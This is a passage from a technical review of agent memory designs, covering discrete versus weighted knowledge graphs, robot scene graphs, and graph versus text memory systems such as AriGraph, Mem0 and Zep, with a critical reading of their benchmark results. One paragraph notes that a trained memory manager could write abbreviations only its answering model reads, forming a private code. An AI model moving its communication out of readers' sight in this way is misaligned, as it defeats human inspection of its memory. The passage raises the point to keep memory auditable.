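RoomKG and the text games suit triples because the programs behind them already store the world as discrete facts, such as whether Sarah is in the kitchen. Triples suit physical scenes less well. Suppose a robot has to reach across a table for a sponge without knocking over a cup. The cup is full, its centre is 4 cm from the edge, and its handle sticks out over the floor. The robot last saw the cup clearly a minute ago. Its memory contains the triple (cup, on, table), which includes none of these details.

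The triple would be the same if the cup stood empty in the middle of the table, so a policy given only this triple must move the arm the same way in both cases. The triple leaves out a continuous quantity (the distance to the edge), a degree of belief (how likely the cup is to still be there) and a visual detail (which way the handle points). It may also leave out features the schema's author never thought of, such as a tablecloth that the arm could catch. *From Pixels to Concepts* (2026), a paper on robot mapping, calls rigid, hand-made schemas unsuitable for the complex interactions that people now expect of robots.

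### Four ways to describe the cup

The simplest fix is to add another relation, such as (cup, near_edge_of, table) for anything within 5 cm of the edge. This is easy to read, but a cup at 4.9 cm gets the relation and one at 5.1 cm doesn't. A triple can also have a number as its tail, as in (cup, cm_from_edge, 4). However, an encoder that looks up a separate learned vector for each node would treat 4 and 5 as unrelated names, so the network has to receive the distance as a numeric input.

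With coordinates attached to the cup's node, the agent can plan a path that clears the cup by a chosen margin. The reader has more work to do, because a position such as (1.32, 0.58, 0.76) means little without the table's position and size. Coordinates can also look more certain than they are. Suppose the arm nudges the cup 3 cm towards the edge, and the cup falls if its centre passes the edge. If the estimate of 4 cm has a normally distributed error with standard deviation $\sigma$, the chance of a fall is

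$$\Pr(d < 3) = \Phi\left(\frac{3 - 4}{\sigma}\right)$$

where $d$ is the true distance and $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. The chance is about 2% if $\sigma$ is 0.5 cm and about 31% if it is 2 cm. The stored distance is the same in both cases, so the agent needs $\sigma$ as well.

A probability on a triple expresses uncertainty about whether the triple is true. A weight of 0.9 on (cup, on, table) allows for a 10% chance that someone has moved the cup, but it doesn't indicate how close the cup is to the edge of the table.

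The designer can also attach a free vector, such as an image network's embedding of the cup. The vector may capture the handle, the coffee or a crack, even if nobody named these features in advance. A person can't read them from the numbers, but a program can score how similar the vector is to the embedding of a phrase such as "a full cup". If the vector also encodes where the cup stands, the agent may ignore the triple that records its location.

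### GATA, a graph made of edge strengths

An early experiment compared numeric edges with discrete ones directly. Adhikari, Yuan and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Dynamic Belief Graphs to Generalize on Text-Based Games*, built an agent called GATA for the cooking games that Mu and colleagues later used. Its graph has a slot for every combination of 10 relations and 99 entities, and each slot holds a number between −1 and 1 for the strength of that edge. This makes $10 \times 99 \times 99 = 98{,}010$ numbers. The agent updates them in three stages:

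$$\Delta g_t = f(G_{t-1}, o_t, a_{t-1}), \qquad h_t = \text{RNN}(\Delta g_t, h_{t-1}), \qquad G_t = d(h_t)$$

A network $f$ combines the old graph $G_{t-1}$, the new text $o_t$ and the last action $a_{t-1}$ into an update. A recurrent network adds the update to a hidden vector $h_t$, and a decoder $d$ computes the whole new graph from that vector.

The hidden vector apparently has only 64 numbers, and all 98,010 edge strengths are computed from them. GATA's memory is therefore a vector, which it decodes into a graph at each step. This limits what a person can correct by editing the graph. If someone changes an edge, the policy receives the changed value once, but at the next step the decoder computes a new graph from the hidden vector. The edit lasts only to the extent that it influenced the vector's update. The edge strengths also aren't probabilities, because nothing in the training makes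 a strength of 0.6 correspond to a 60% chance that the relation holds.

Adhikari and colleagues trained the updater before the agent played for reward, and without showing it any correct graphs. They tried two tasks. In the first, a decoder had to reconstruct the game's text, word by word, from the graph and the last action. In the second, a network $D$ had to tell the true text from text taken at random from elsewhere in the data. For one true text $o$ and one false text $\tilde o$, the loss is

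$$-\log D(o, G_t) - \log\big(1 - D(\tilde o, G_t)\big)$$

which is small when $D$ gives the true text a probability near 1 and the false one a probability near 0. The network chose correctly in 97% of test cases. That may not require a very detailed graph, since a random text often describes a different room with different food. By the published equations, the updater has also already read $o_t$ when it produces $G_t$. Neither task, then, directly rewards it for remembering things that have gone out of sight.

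The discrete version, GATA-GTP, writes commands that add or delete triples. For example, when the player walks from the backyard into a shed, it adds (player, at, shed) and (toolbox, in, shed) and deletes (player, at, backyard). It learned these commands from the games' true graphs, which is much stronger supervision, but during play it has to build its graph from the text, as GATA does.

### Scores of the weighted and discrete graphs

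Levels 1 and 2 take place in one room, and levels 3 and 4 in several. Level 5 mixes the other four. The table gives the percentage of available points on unseen games after training on 100 games, with GATA trained on the true-or-false task. The averages are plain means over the five levels.

| Input to the policy | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 | Level 5 | Average | Average, 20 training games |
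|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text, no memory | 62.5 | 32.0 | 38.3 | 17.7 | 34.6 | 37.0 | 31.0 |
| Text, recurrent memory | 58.8 | 31.0 | 36.7 | 21.4 | 27.4 | 35.1 | 32.4 |
| Discrete graph (GATA-GTP) | 37.5 | 31.0 | 45.0 | 13.6 | 18.7 | 29.2 | 31.4 |
| Discrete graph and text | 62.5 | 32.0 | 51.7 | 21.8 | 23.5 | 38.3 | 34.9 |
| Weighted graph (GATA) | 62.5 | 30.0 | 51.7 | 23.6 | 36.0 | 40.8 | 37.6 |
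| Weighted graph and text | 62.5 | 33.0 | 46.7 | 25.9 | 33.4 | 40.3 | 37.6 |
| True graph | 95.0 | 95.0 | 70.0 | 37.3 | 52.8 | 70.0 | 41.8 |

When the policy received only a graph, it scored about 12 points more with the weighted graph than with the discrete one after 100 training games, and 6 more after 20. When it also received the text, the gap shrank to 2 to 3 points, presumably because the policy could use the text to compensate for errors in the discrete graph.

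These figures are less reliable than they look. Each test score probably comes from a single trained agent, because every level 2 score is a whole percentage, as it would be if one agent played 20 games worth five points each. For each type of input, the paper's main table also shows only the graph encoder initialization that did best on the test games. Its headline result, a 24.2% average improvement over the agent with text and no memory, was selected this way, and the other initialization of the same agent gives 6.7%. Much of the 24.2% also comes from level 3 with 20 training games, where the score rose from 16.7 to 41.7. Without that setting, the average improvement would be about 10%. Still, averaged over all eight published variants of each agent, GATA improved on the baseline by 14% and GATA-GTP by about 1%, so GATA's lead over GATA-GTP doesn't depend on the selection.

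Adhikari and colleagues suspect that the discrete graph does worse because errors build up over an episode and each edge is rounded to present or absent, while a weighted graph recovers from errors more easily. This seems plausible. The true graph is discrete too, and the agent that received it did far better than any other, so discreteness alone can't be the problem. The true graph also includes things the agent hasn't seen, however, which exaggerates that agent's lead. In these games, a correct set of triples describes the state completely, so the experiment concerns how easily a network can learn and maintain a graph. It doesn't test the loss of quantities such as the cup's distance from the edge.

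GATA's results also don't show that a graph is better than a plain vector. GATA's updater learned from extra game data before the agent began to play, but the agent with recurrent text memory had no such training. A fair comparison would need an agent with a recurrent vector trained on the same data and task.

### What a person can read from GATA's graph

Adhikari and colleagues compared those two memories, using linear probes like those in the Sokoban study. For each pair of entities, the probe took GATA's ten edge strengths and the two embeddings as input and predicted which relations held between the entities. They trained it on 100 games and tested it on 20 others. The table gives the percentage of pairs for which the probe predicted every relation correctly.

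| Source of the numbers | Related pairs | Unrelated pairs | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random numbers | 0 | 99 | 49 |
| Recurrent text network, trained to reconstruct text | 61 | 83 | 72 |
| GATA, trained to tell true text from false | 65 | 84 | 75 |
| GATA, trained to reconstruct text | 70 | 86 | 78 |
| True graph | 97 | 96 | 97 |

GATA's graph clearly contains information about the game, but the recurrent network, trained on the same data and task, came within 6 points of it. Even that difference may overstate GATA's advantage, because its numbers are already sorted by pair of nodes, unlike those in a hidden vector.

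Even with a score of 78%, a program also might not be able to print a readable graph from the edge strengths. The 99 entities form 9,702 ordered pairs, and a typical correct graph in these games has about 30 edges. A probe that found 70% of those edges and wrongly marked 14% of the unrelated pairs as related would output 21 correct edges and more than 1,300 false ones. The test used plausible pairs, so the error rate over all pairs is probably lower, but even a 1% rate would produce almost 100 false edges.

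Reading the slots directly is no easier. The true graph's slice for the relation "is" is almost all zeros, while GATA's version is dense. The numbers in the slice labeled "is" may not represent that relation, because nothing in training forces them to. Adhikari and colleagues acknowledge that the graphs aren't interpretable and are technically "recurrent hidden states". They hope future training methods will make the graphs sparser, but add that this might not improve play.

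### Later work on the same problem

Yu (2023), in *Constructing Temporal Dynamic Knowledge Graphs from Interactive Text-based Games*, tried to make the discrete graph more accurate instead. Yu retrained GATA-GTP's updater, and its commands had an F1 score of 0.969 when the updater started each step from a correct graph. When it built on its own earlier output, the final graph scored 0.782. The two scores measure slightly different things, but the drop is consistent with errors accumulating.

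Yu's updater changes one node or edge at a time, receives the result before making the next change, and timestamps each addition. Its final graphs scored 0.849 with timestamps and 0.797 without, so the timestamps account for most of the gain. In a graph of 30 edges, a score of 0.849 corresponds to four or five missing edges and about as many false ones. The updater can also represent two apples separately, one on the table and one on a chair, where the old commands would put a single apple in both places. One published graph labels the kitchen "livingroom" and omits a yellow apple. A reader can spot both mistakes by comparing the graph with the text. Yu didn't test whether the better graphs led to better play.

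In the more recent *Textual Belief States for World Models* (Gao, Dong and colleagues, 2026), a language model turns the history of a text game into a list of readable predicates, then predicts the next observation from only that list and the action. In HEX-RL, by contrast, text could bypass the graph. Training also rewards the model for the share of facts whose removal makes the prediction worse, which discourages it from listing facts that don't help. Gao and colleagues include a version that replaces the list with learned vectors under the same restriction, so the two versions are more closely matched than GATA and GATA-GTP. The paper evaluates prediction and the quality of the state, but not how well an agent plays.

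### Robot maps that combine names and numbers

In robotics, a *scene graph* has objects or rooms as nodes and their relations as edges. *A Review Of Robotic World Models For Dynamic Environments* (2026) attributes the popularity of scene graphs partly to their being more explicit and easier to understand than flat maps such as point clouds. In most recent systems, each node has both triples and numbers. In *OP3DSG* (Kim and Kim, 2026), the relations include "on", "near" and "provide power", and parts such as handles and lids have their own nodes, which would help with the cup. When the robot has to go to an object, it uses the node's 3D location as the goal. *Relationship-Aware Hierarchical 3D Scene Graph for Task Reasoning* (2026) describes a four-legged robot whose graph also stores embeddings of objects and their relations. The robot uses these embeddings to find the objects a task requires.

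A readable edge in such a map may still be a guess. *OpenSplatGraph* (2026) points out that many systems use a vision-language model to infer relations from 2D images, so the relations are only weakly connected to the 3D geometry. If the model's output places the cup on the table but the coordinates place it beside the table, someone has to decide which to believe. The paper's system keeps a dense map alongside a scene graph and uses the map to extract objects reliably.

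Graphs usually store coordinates as single estimates, with no record of their error. *Probabilistic Scene Graphs* (Ali, Antonazzi and colleagues, 2026) gives each node a mean position $\mu$, a covariance matrix $\Sigma$ that describes how far the object extends, and the number $\kappa$ of measured points used to estimate them. The uncertainty about the position is then $\Sigma / \kappa$. If the cup's points have a standard deviation of 3 cm in the direction of the edge, 9 points locate its centre to within $3/\sqrt{9} = 1$ cm and 900 points to within 0.1 cm. This supplies the $\sigma$ that the arm's planner needs. However, $\kappa$ does not show how many viewpoints the points came from. A close view of one side of the cup yields hundreds of points, so the calculated uncertainty is small even though the estimated centre is too near the camera.

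The readable parts of this graph are less flexible. The formal definition allows uncertainty about labels and relations, but the working system treats both as certain. It also never matches two nodes with different labels, so if the camera software labels the object a cup in one frame and a bowl in the next, the map can end up with both. Each edge links neighbouring objects and stores a number measuring how much they differ in position, shape and label. The edge between cup and table therefore doesn't record which is on top, though a program can work that out from their positions and extents. A mean and a covariance don't specify where the table ends, so the system also stores a finer graph of small patches inside each object to help locate its boundary.

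### Beliefs about objects out of sight

The robot may also have to look for a cup it hasn't found. The planner in *Integrated Exploration and Sequential Manipulation on Scene Graph with LLM-based Situated Replanning* (2026) uses a language model to guess the most likely room and container, adds the guess to the graph as an edge, and replaces it when an observation contradicts it. Each guess is easy to read, but the graph doesn't record how much more likely it was than the second-best guess. *GAVEL* (2026) keeps the full distribution over locations and uses it to estimate the cost of a plan and reorder its tasks. *Estimating Commonsense Scene Composition on Belief Scene Graphs* (2025) describes graphs with probabilistic nodes for objects the robot hasn't seen.

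Storing a separate probability for each edge loses the correlations between facts. Suppose a cup and its saucer are always together, on the table with probability 0.6 or in the sink with probability 0.4. If the graph stores 0.6 for each "on table" edge and the agent multiplies them, it gets a probability of 0.36 that both are on the table, instead of 0.6. *Tru-POMDP* (2025) avoids this by storing several complete scene graphs, each with a weight. A language model proposes the first set, and the belief update of Kaelbling and colleagues adjusts the weights.

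The same update handles the absence of an object, which RoomKG's triples couldn't. If the robot sees the table clearly and there is no cup on it, every graph that puts the cup there loses its weight. A person can read any one of the graphs, but would need a program to summarize what a few hundred of them have in common.

### Choosing a form for the graph

| Graph | What it preserves for the agent | What it preserves for the reader |
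|---|---|---|
| Discrete triples | Facts that fit the schema | Every fact, though not how certain it is |
| Edges with probabilities | Uncertainty about single facts | Every fact and its probability, provided the probabilities are accurate |
| Edges with free learned strengths (GATA) | Whatever helped with the training task | Very little without a probe |
| Nodes with coordinates and error estimates | Distances and safety margins | Values that a person can check with a ruler or a drawing |
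| Nodes with free vectors | Visual detail and features nobody named | The names and relations, but not what the vector adds |

A graph can contain numbers and still be interpretable. People agreed beforehand on what a distance in centimetres or a probability means, whereas the meaning of GATA's strengths and of an image embedding depends on what a network learned. For the robot and the cup, a designer could use the embedding only to recognize the cup and let the named distance and its error determine the arm's path. A person could then check and change those numbers. But the tablecloth has no named field, so it could no longer affect the path, even if the embedding captured it.

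## Graph and vector memory in language-model agents

A language model can use text as its memory. The agent writes what it remembers into the *prompt*, the text the model receives before it produces an answer or an action. The model turns the prompt into vectors internally, but a person can still read it. This narrows the difference between graph and vector memories, because most systems called "vector memory" also store readable text and use embeddings only to find it.

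### Text that vectors help to find

When a new query arrives, such a system ranks its stored passages by cosine similarity,

$$\text{sim}(q, m) = \frac{e_q \cdot e_m}{\lVert e_q \rVert\, \lVert e_m \rVert}$$

where $e_q$ and $e_m$ are the embeddings of the query and the passage, and copies the top few into the prompt. The usual name for this is retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG.

Suppose a user once wrote "walnuts make my throat swell" and now asks for a cake recipe. A vector memory scores the walnut message 0.41 and an old message about a birthday party 0.58. The prompt has room for only one, so the system retrieves the party message. Anyone who reads the two messages can see that it retrieved the wrong one, but not why the party message scored higher, because the scores are computed from hundreds of learned numbers.

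Unlike stored text, memory held as hidden activations contains no sentences to read. *AriGraph* (Anokhin, Semenov and colleagues, 2024) mentions two designs of this kind. The Recurrent Memory Transformer passes learned vectors from one segment of text to the next, and Mamba updates a hidden state of fixed size, much as the recurrent network did in the house with Sarah. The comparisons below are all between graphs and stored text, so they don't show how graphs compare with these designs.

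Graph memories vary widely. Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Graph-based Agent Memory*, survey knowledge graphs, graphs with timestamps, hypergraphs (in which one edge can join several nodes), trees and hybrids. They also count a plain log as a chain-shaped graph, and a vector store as a graph in which similarity scores connect every pair of entries. Their claim that graphs provide a foundation for "explainable agent behavior" can't apply to everything this definition covers, because a reader can learn how two entries are related from an edge labelled "allergic to" but not from a similarity score of 0.41.

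### How AriGraph works

AriGraph combines triples with stored text. Suppose its agent, Ariadne, is playing a treasure hunt and opens a red locker. Inside are a brass key and a note that the key opens the blue locker. The agent then does the following:

1. A language model extracts triples from the game's text, such as (brass key, is in, red locker) and (brass key, opens, blue locker).
2. The program collects older triples about the same objects, and the model lists any that the new ones replace. If the agent takes the key, (brass key, is in, inventory) replaces the triple about the red locker. The instructions tell the model to keep an old triple when in doubt.
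3. The program stores the full text of the observation as an *episode* and links it to every triple extracted from it.
4. To prepare for the next decision, an embedding model finds the triples most similar to a query. The search then continues from the objects in those triples, up to a set depth.
5. The program ranks the episodes by how many of the retrieved triples they are linked to.

If episode $i$ has $N_i$ triples and the search retrieved $n_i$ of them, its score is

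$$\text{rel}_i = \frac{n_i}{N_i} \log_2 N_i$$

An episode with eight triples, four of them retrieved, scores $0.5 \times 3 = 1.5$, while one with two triples, both retrieved, scores 1. An episode with a single triple always scores 0, since its text probably adds little information beyond the triple.

The retrieved triples and episodes go into the prompt with the goal, the current observation and the recent history. The model updates a written plan, states a reason and chooses from a list of valid commands. Ordinary code uses the graph to list unexplored exits and to find routes for commands such as "go to kitchen".

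The links between triples and episodes make the memory easier to check. A reader who doubts that the brass key opens the blue locker can look up the note that triple came from. With the older text-game agents, this was possible only if someone had kept the game's text. But Anokhin and colleagues measured only how fast the graph grew and changed, not how many triples were correct, because the same facts can take many forms in a graph.

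### AriGraph's results in games

Anokhin and colleagues also tested Ariadne's planning and decision modules with five other kinds of memory: the full history, a running summary, plain vector retrieval, and two more elaborate text memories, Simulacra and Reflexion. All the agents used a version of GPT-4 from January 2024. Ariadne finished a treasure hunt with 12 rooms in about 50 steps, and another with 36 rooms. None of the other agents finished even the smaller one. In a cooking game, only Ariadne and the Reflexion agent succeeded, the latter on its second attempt, after writing down lessons from the first.

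The stored episodes helped most in the cooking game, where the agent had to recall the exact recipe, a task that suits saved text. They helped less in the house-tidying game, where the main difficulty was discarding old locations, a task that suits triples the agent can update.

Each score is the average of an agent's best three of five runs, so an agent that finished three times and scored nothing twice would get a perfect 1.0 instead of 0.6. Every language-model agent was scored this way, so the ranking may well be right, but the scores overstate how reliable Ariadne is. Ariadne also uses its graph to find routes and list unexplored exits, and the other agents apparently had neither feature. Some of the gain may therefore come from better navigation rather than better recall.

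Ariadne also outscored three reinforcement learning agents, including GATA, on all four levels of a simpler cooking benchmark. This is weak evidence about memory, because GPT-4 had already learned a great deal about kitchens in training. It solved the first two levels with only the full history as its memory.

In the dungeon game NetHack, an agent that received text about only its current room averaged 342 points. Ariadne, which had the same limited view plus its graph, averaged 593, and an agent that received the whole explored level averaged 675. Each agent had only three runs and scores varied widely, so a t-test on the first two averages gives a p-value of about 0.15. The first agent had neither a graph nor any comparable memory of the level, so the experiment tests the effect of having a memory rather than the effect of having a graph.

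### Mem0 and Zep

Two commercial systems, Mem0 and Zep, apply similar ideas to conversations. Mem0 has a plain form and a graph form, which makes it useful for comparing the two approaches. *Mem0* (Chhikara, Khant and colleagues, 2025), written by employees of the company that sells the system, describes both forms. In the plain form, a language model extracts short facts from each exchange and compares each fact with the ten most similar memories. It then adds the fact, updates a memory, deletes one that the fact contradicts, or does nothing. The graph form stores triples and marks outdated ones as invalid instead of deleting them, so the agent can still answer questions about the past.

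On LoCoMo, a set of ten long conversations with about 200 questions each, the graph form scored about 2% higher than the plain one. *Does Memory Need Graphs?* (Hu, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reprints scores from an outside benchmark, HaluMem, in which the graph form also answered more questions correctly, 54.7% against 53.0% for the plain form. On longer conversations the figures were 32.4% and 28.1%. So the graph seems to help Mem0 a little. It didn't help with updates, which the plain form handled correctly 25.5% of the time and the graph form 24.5%. In most of the other cases, the system missed the update altogether, so anyone reading either memory will often find an old fact with no sign that it has expired.

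Zep did better on updates in the same test, with 47.3% correct, and answered 55.5% and 50.2% of the questions. Zep also gives time a larger role. According to *ElephantBroker* (2026), which describes a competing system, each edge has four timestamps. Two record when a fact began and ceased to be true, and two record when the system stored and retired it. If Sarah changed jobs in March and mentioned it in May, the graph can hold both dates. *Beyond Dialogue Time* (2026) objects that Zep ignores time when it retrieves memories. If so, the dates may help a reader more than they help the search. HaluMem doesn't report which language and embedding models each system used, so we can't tell from its scores whether the timestamps explain Zep's lead.

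The developers' own scores are even harder to compare. *Memanto* (2026) reports 89.8% for its vector-only system on LongMemEval, a set of 500 questions about long chat histories, while *Agent Zero Memory* (2026) lists Zep at 71.2%. Neither figure comes from a test that changed only the form of the memory.

### Matched tests of graphs and text

Hu and colleagues ran a more careful comparison on LongMemEval. They used the same language models and embedding models for both memories and picked a strong version of each. The flat memory has one entry per chat session, with a summary, facts and keywords, while the graph has one entry per entity, with a written description. They tested each memory in two ways, giving the answering model either the original sessions that the memory pointed to or only the memory's entries. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

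| Chat history and answering model | Sessions, flat | Sessions, graph | Entries, flat | Entries, graph |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shorter, Llama 3.1 8B | 61.4 | 62.0 | 57.0 | 51.8 |
| Shorter, GPT-4o | 76.0 | 89.2 | 75.2 | 69.0 |
| Longer, Llama 3.1 8B | 52.6 | 54.8 | 47.8 | 42.8 |
| Longer, GPT-4o | 63.8 | 75.4 | 62.0 | 59.2 |

In every comparison, the graph did better when it served as an index to the original text and worse when it replaced that text. One reason for the worse results, according to Hu and colleagues, is that each flat entry covers a whole session, so 20 flat entries contain more information than 20 entity descriptions.

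The graph's edges contributed very little to the wins. Following them from the matched entities to their neighbours raised the share of relevant sessions among the top ten from 99.04% to 99.28%. The version in the table doesn't follow edges, and finds entities by comparing the query's embedding with those of their descriptions. A graph of bare triples, searched by entity name, did worse than the flat memory on the longer histories. The wins probably came more from grouping information by person or thing than from the relations between them.

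Better retrieval may not explain the whole gain either. With GPT-4o on the shorter histories, the share of relevant sessions in the top five results was 4 percentage points higher with the graph, but accuracy was 13 points higher. In one example from Hu and colleagues, the graph version also put more details about time into the prompt, which confused the small model but might have helped the larger one.

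A test by Rusu, Khanzadeh and Alalfi (2026), in *Selective Forgetting*, supports the right-hand half of the table. Their graph system answers questions from a small set of linked nodes, while their baseline uses the exact text of the five most similar messages. A language model judge accepted 45.4% of the graph system's answers and 53.6% of the baseline's. The gap was widest for questions about something the assistant had said earlier (60.7% against 91.1%). Rusu and colleagues suggest that splitting a message into entities discards the exact wording these questions depend on. The graph system did better only on questions about time, by two questions out of 133. They used one small model for extraction and caution that their results apply to this kind of pipeline rather than to graphs in general.

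*Memory Tax* (He, Zhoubian and colleagues, 2026) is the largest of these comparisons. It covers more recent language models and 11 memory systems, three of which are graph-based. The table shows the percentage of correct answers for the graph systems and some baselines. The last column comes from MINT-Eval, which has more complex questions.

| What the model receives | LongMemEval, Qwen3.5-4B | LongMemEval, Qwen3.6-27B | LongMemEval, GPT-5.6 Luna | MINT-Eval, GPT-5.6 Luna |
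|---|---|---|---|---|
| No history | 9.0 | 9.0 | 17.6 | 8.5 |
| Full history | 58.6 | 68.4 | 84.0 | 39.7 |
| Original text, two rounds of retrieval | 72.2 | 81.4 | 90.0 | 34.5 |
| HippoRAG2 (graph) | 68.8 | 78.2 | 81.0 | 27.8 |
| MAGMA (graph) | 60.8 | 68.2 | 76.0 | 29.5 |
| PlugMem (graph) | 68.0 | 75.8 | 70.0 | 37.8 |

Across three benchmarks and three language models, the graph systems scored below two rounds of retrieval from the original text in 25 of 27 comparisons. They also scored below a single round, an easier baseline, in 23 of 27. The other eight systems did about as badly, losing 65 of 72 comparisons against two rounds, so the problem seems to be processing the text rather than using graphs in particular. PlugMem's 3.3-point lead on MINT-Eval suggests that processing can help when questions require more than finding a passage.

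With the smallest model, all three graph systems scored higher on LongMemEval than the full history did, but with GPT-5.6 Luna all three scored lower. The memory systems' scores with Luna are all whole percentages, which suggests only 100 questions, so small gaps in those results mean little. Still, AriGraph's advantage over full history, measured with a model from early 2024, may not hold with a current one.

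He and colleagues also looked for the cause of the losses. They traced sampled facts from the original text into each memory. PlugMem preserved 79.6% of them fully, and the other facts lost some detail or disappeared. They then skipped the search and gave the answering model the correct memory entries. MAGMA's score rose nearly to the model's score with the correct original passages. So MAGMA had stored most of the information it needed, and its losses came mainly from retrieval.

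### The cost of building a graph

Graph memory adds the most time when the agent writes to it. For the longer histories in Hu and colleagues' test, building the graph took 1,781 minutes, compared with 452 for the flat memory, and retrieval took 574 milliseconds per question, compared with 240. On the shorter histories, the two were equally fast to search, but the graph took over seven times as long to build. Most of the building can happen between conversations, so a user might never notice it, but the computation still costs money.

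Storing chat sessions word for word is much faster and cheaper than extracting memories from them. In *MemDelta* (2026), Mem0 took about two hours and over 1,000 language-model calls to process about 50 sessions, at a cost of at least $0.50. Storing the same sessions word for word took a minute and cost $0.01, with no model calls. Accuracy on 88 matched questions was 72.7% with Mem0 and 73.9% with the word-for-word store, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Replacing the store's embedding model with a weaker one lowered its accuracy to 61.4%, so the choice of embedding model mattered more than the choice between Mem0 and word-for-word storage.

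Any selective memory uses fewer tokens, the word fragments by which providers charge, than sending the whole history every time. Chhikara and colleagues report that Mem0 uses over 90% fewer tokens than the full conversation and that its slowest responses arrive 91% sooner. Ariadne's prompts average 6,000 tokens a step, against 4,000 for plain vector retrieval and 14,000 for the full history by step 150. A graph can also use fewer tokens than other forms of memory. *GAM* (2026) reports that its graph memory used 11% fewer tokens per question than Mem0 and scored 13% higher, with a slightly longer delay, although the two systems differ in more than the graph.

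### Learning what to store

In Mem0, a language model follows written instructions to decide what to add or delete. *Memory-R1* (2025) trains this decision by reinforcement learning. For each new piece of information, a model called the memory manager chooses whether to add, update or delete an entry, or do nothing, and writes any new content. A second model then answers a question from the resulting memory, and the manager earns a reward if the answer is correct. The manager can rewrite existing entries, unlike Kim and colleagues' keep-or-drop network, which learns from a similar reward but can only accept or reject a triple.

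The memory stays readable because it is stored as text, but the reward doesn't require it to be readable. A manager could in principle earn the same reward by writing abbreviations that only the answering model can interpret. The answering model's weights stay fixed while the manager learns, which is one safeguard because the two can't develop a private code together. The text doesn't show why the manager deleted something, since that is encoded in the manager's weights.

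*Memory in the Age of AI Agents* (2025) describes a trend from prompted memory systems like Mem0 towards ones in which reinforcement learning shapes the whole memory. These systems will leave a readable record if they are trained to manage text or triples, but not if they store memory in a trained hidden state.

Training hasn't yet produced a clear advantage over simple retrieval. He and colleagues tested two trained systems, Mem-T and Memory-R2. With GPT-5.6 Luna, the systems scored 78% and 79% on LongMemEval, compared with 90% for the original text. On MINT-Eval, Mem-T scored 38.4%, almost 4 points above retrieval, but Memory-R2 scored well below retrieval.

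### From available facts to the answer

With a language model, a person can save the exact prompt and see which facts were available for a decision. This is an advantage over an agent like KG-A2C, whose graph reached the policy only as a vector and a list of permitted words. But the prompt doesn't show how the model weighed the facts. In one failure that Hu and colleagues describe, the model recognized the user's internet speed, 500 Mbps, in the prompt but still gave a wrong answer, where someone reading only the prompt would have predicted the right one.

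A correct answer doesn't prove that the model used the stored fact. On PersonaMem-v2, a benchmark about users' preferences, GPT-5.6 Luna answered 28.5% of questions correctly with no history and 48.4% with retrieval. Ariadne writes a reason before each command, but the same model generates that reason, and it may leave out what determined the choice.

Experiments that change the memory provide better evidence. When He and colleagues replaced the retrieved entries with the correct ones, accuracy changed, so the answers depend on memory as a whole. Rusu and colleagues built one graph of 27,021 nodes from all the chat histories and deleted the 2,653 that scored lowest on recency, use, connections and age. The share of answers the judge accepted fell from 30.0% to 28.4%, a drop small enough to be chance. This saves space, but the deleted nodes were the least likely to matter, so the result doesn't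 show whether the model relies on the facts it retrieves.

The single-fact edit described earlier would be a sharper test: changing (brass key, opens, blue locker) to (brass key, opens, green locker) and recording which locker Ariadne tries. With AriGraph, the tester would also have to change the episode, because the original note still contains "blue" and the search may put both versions in the prompt. Anyone who wants to correct the agent faces the same problem. Memories that keep the original text have generally given better answers, but each saved passage may still contain the old version of a corrected fact.
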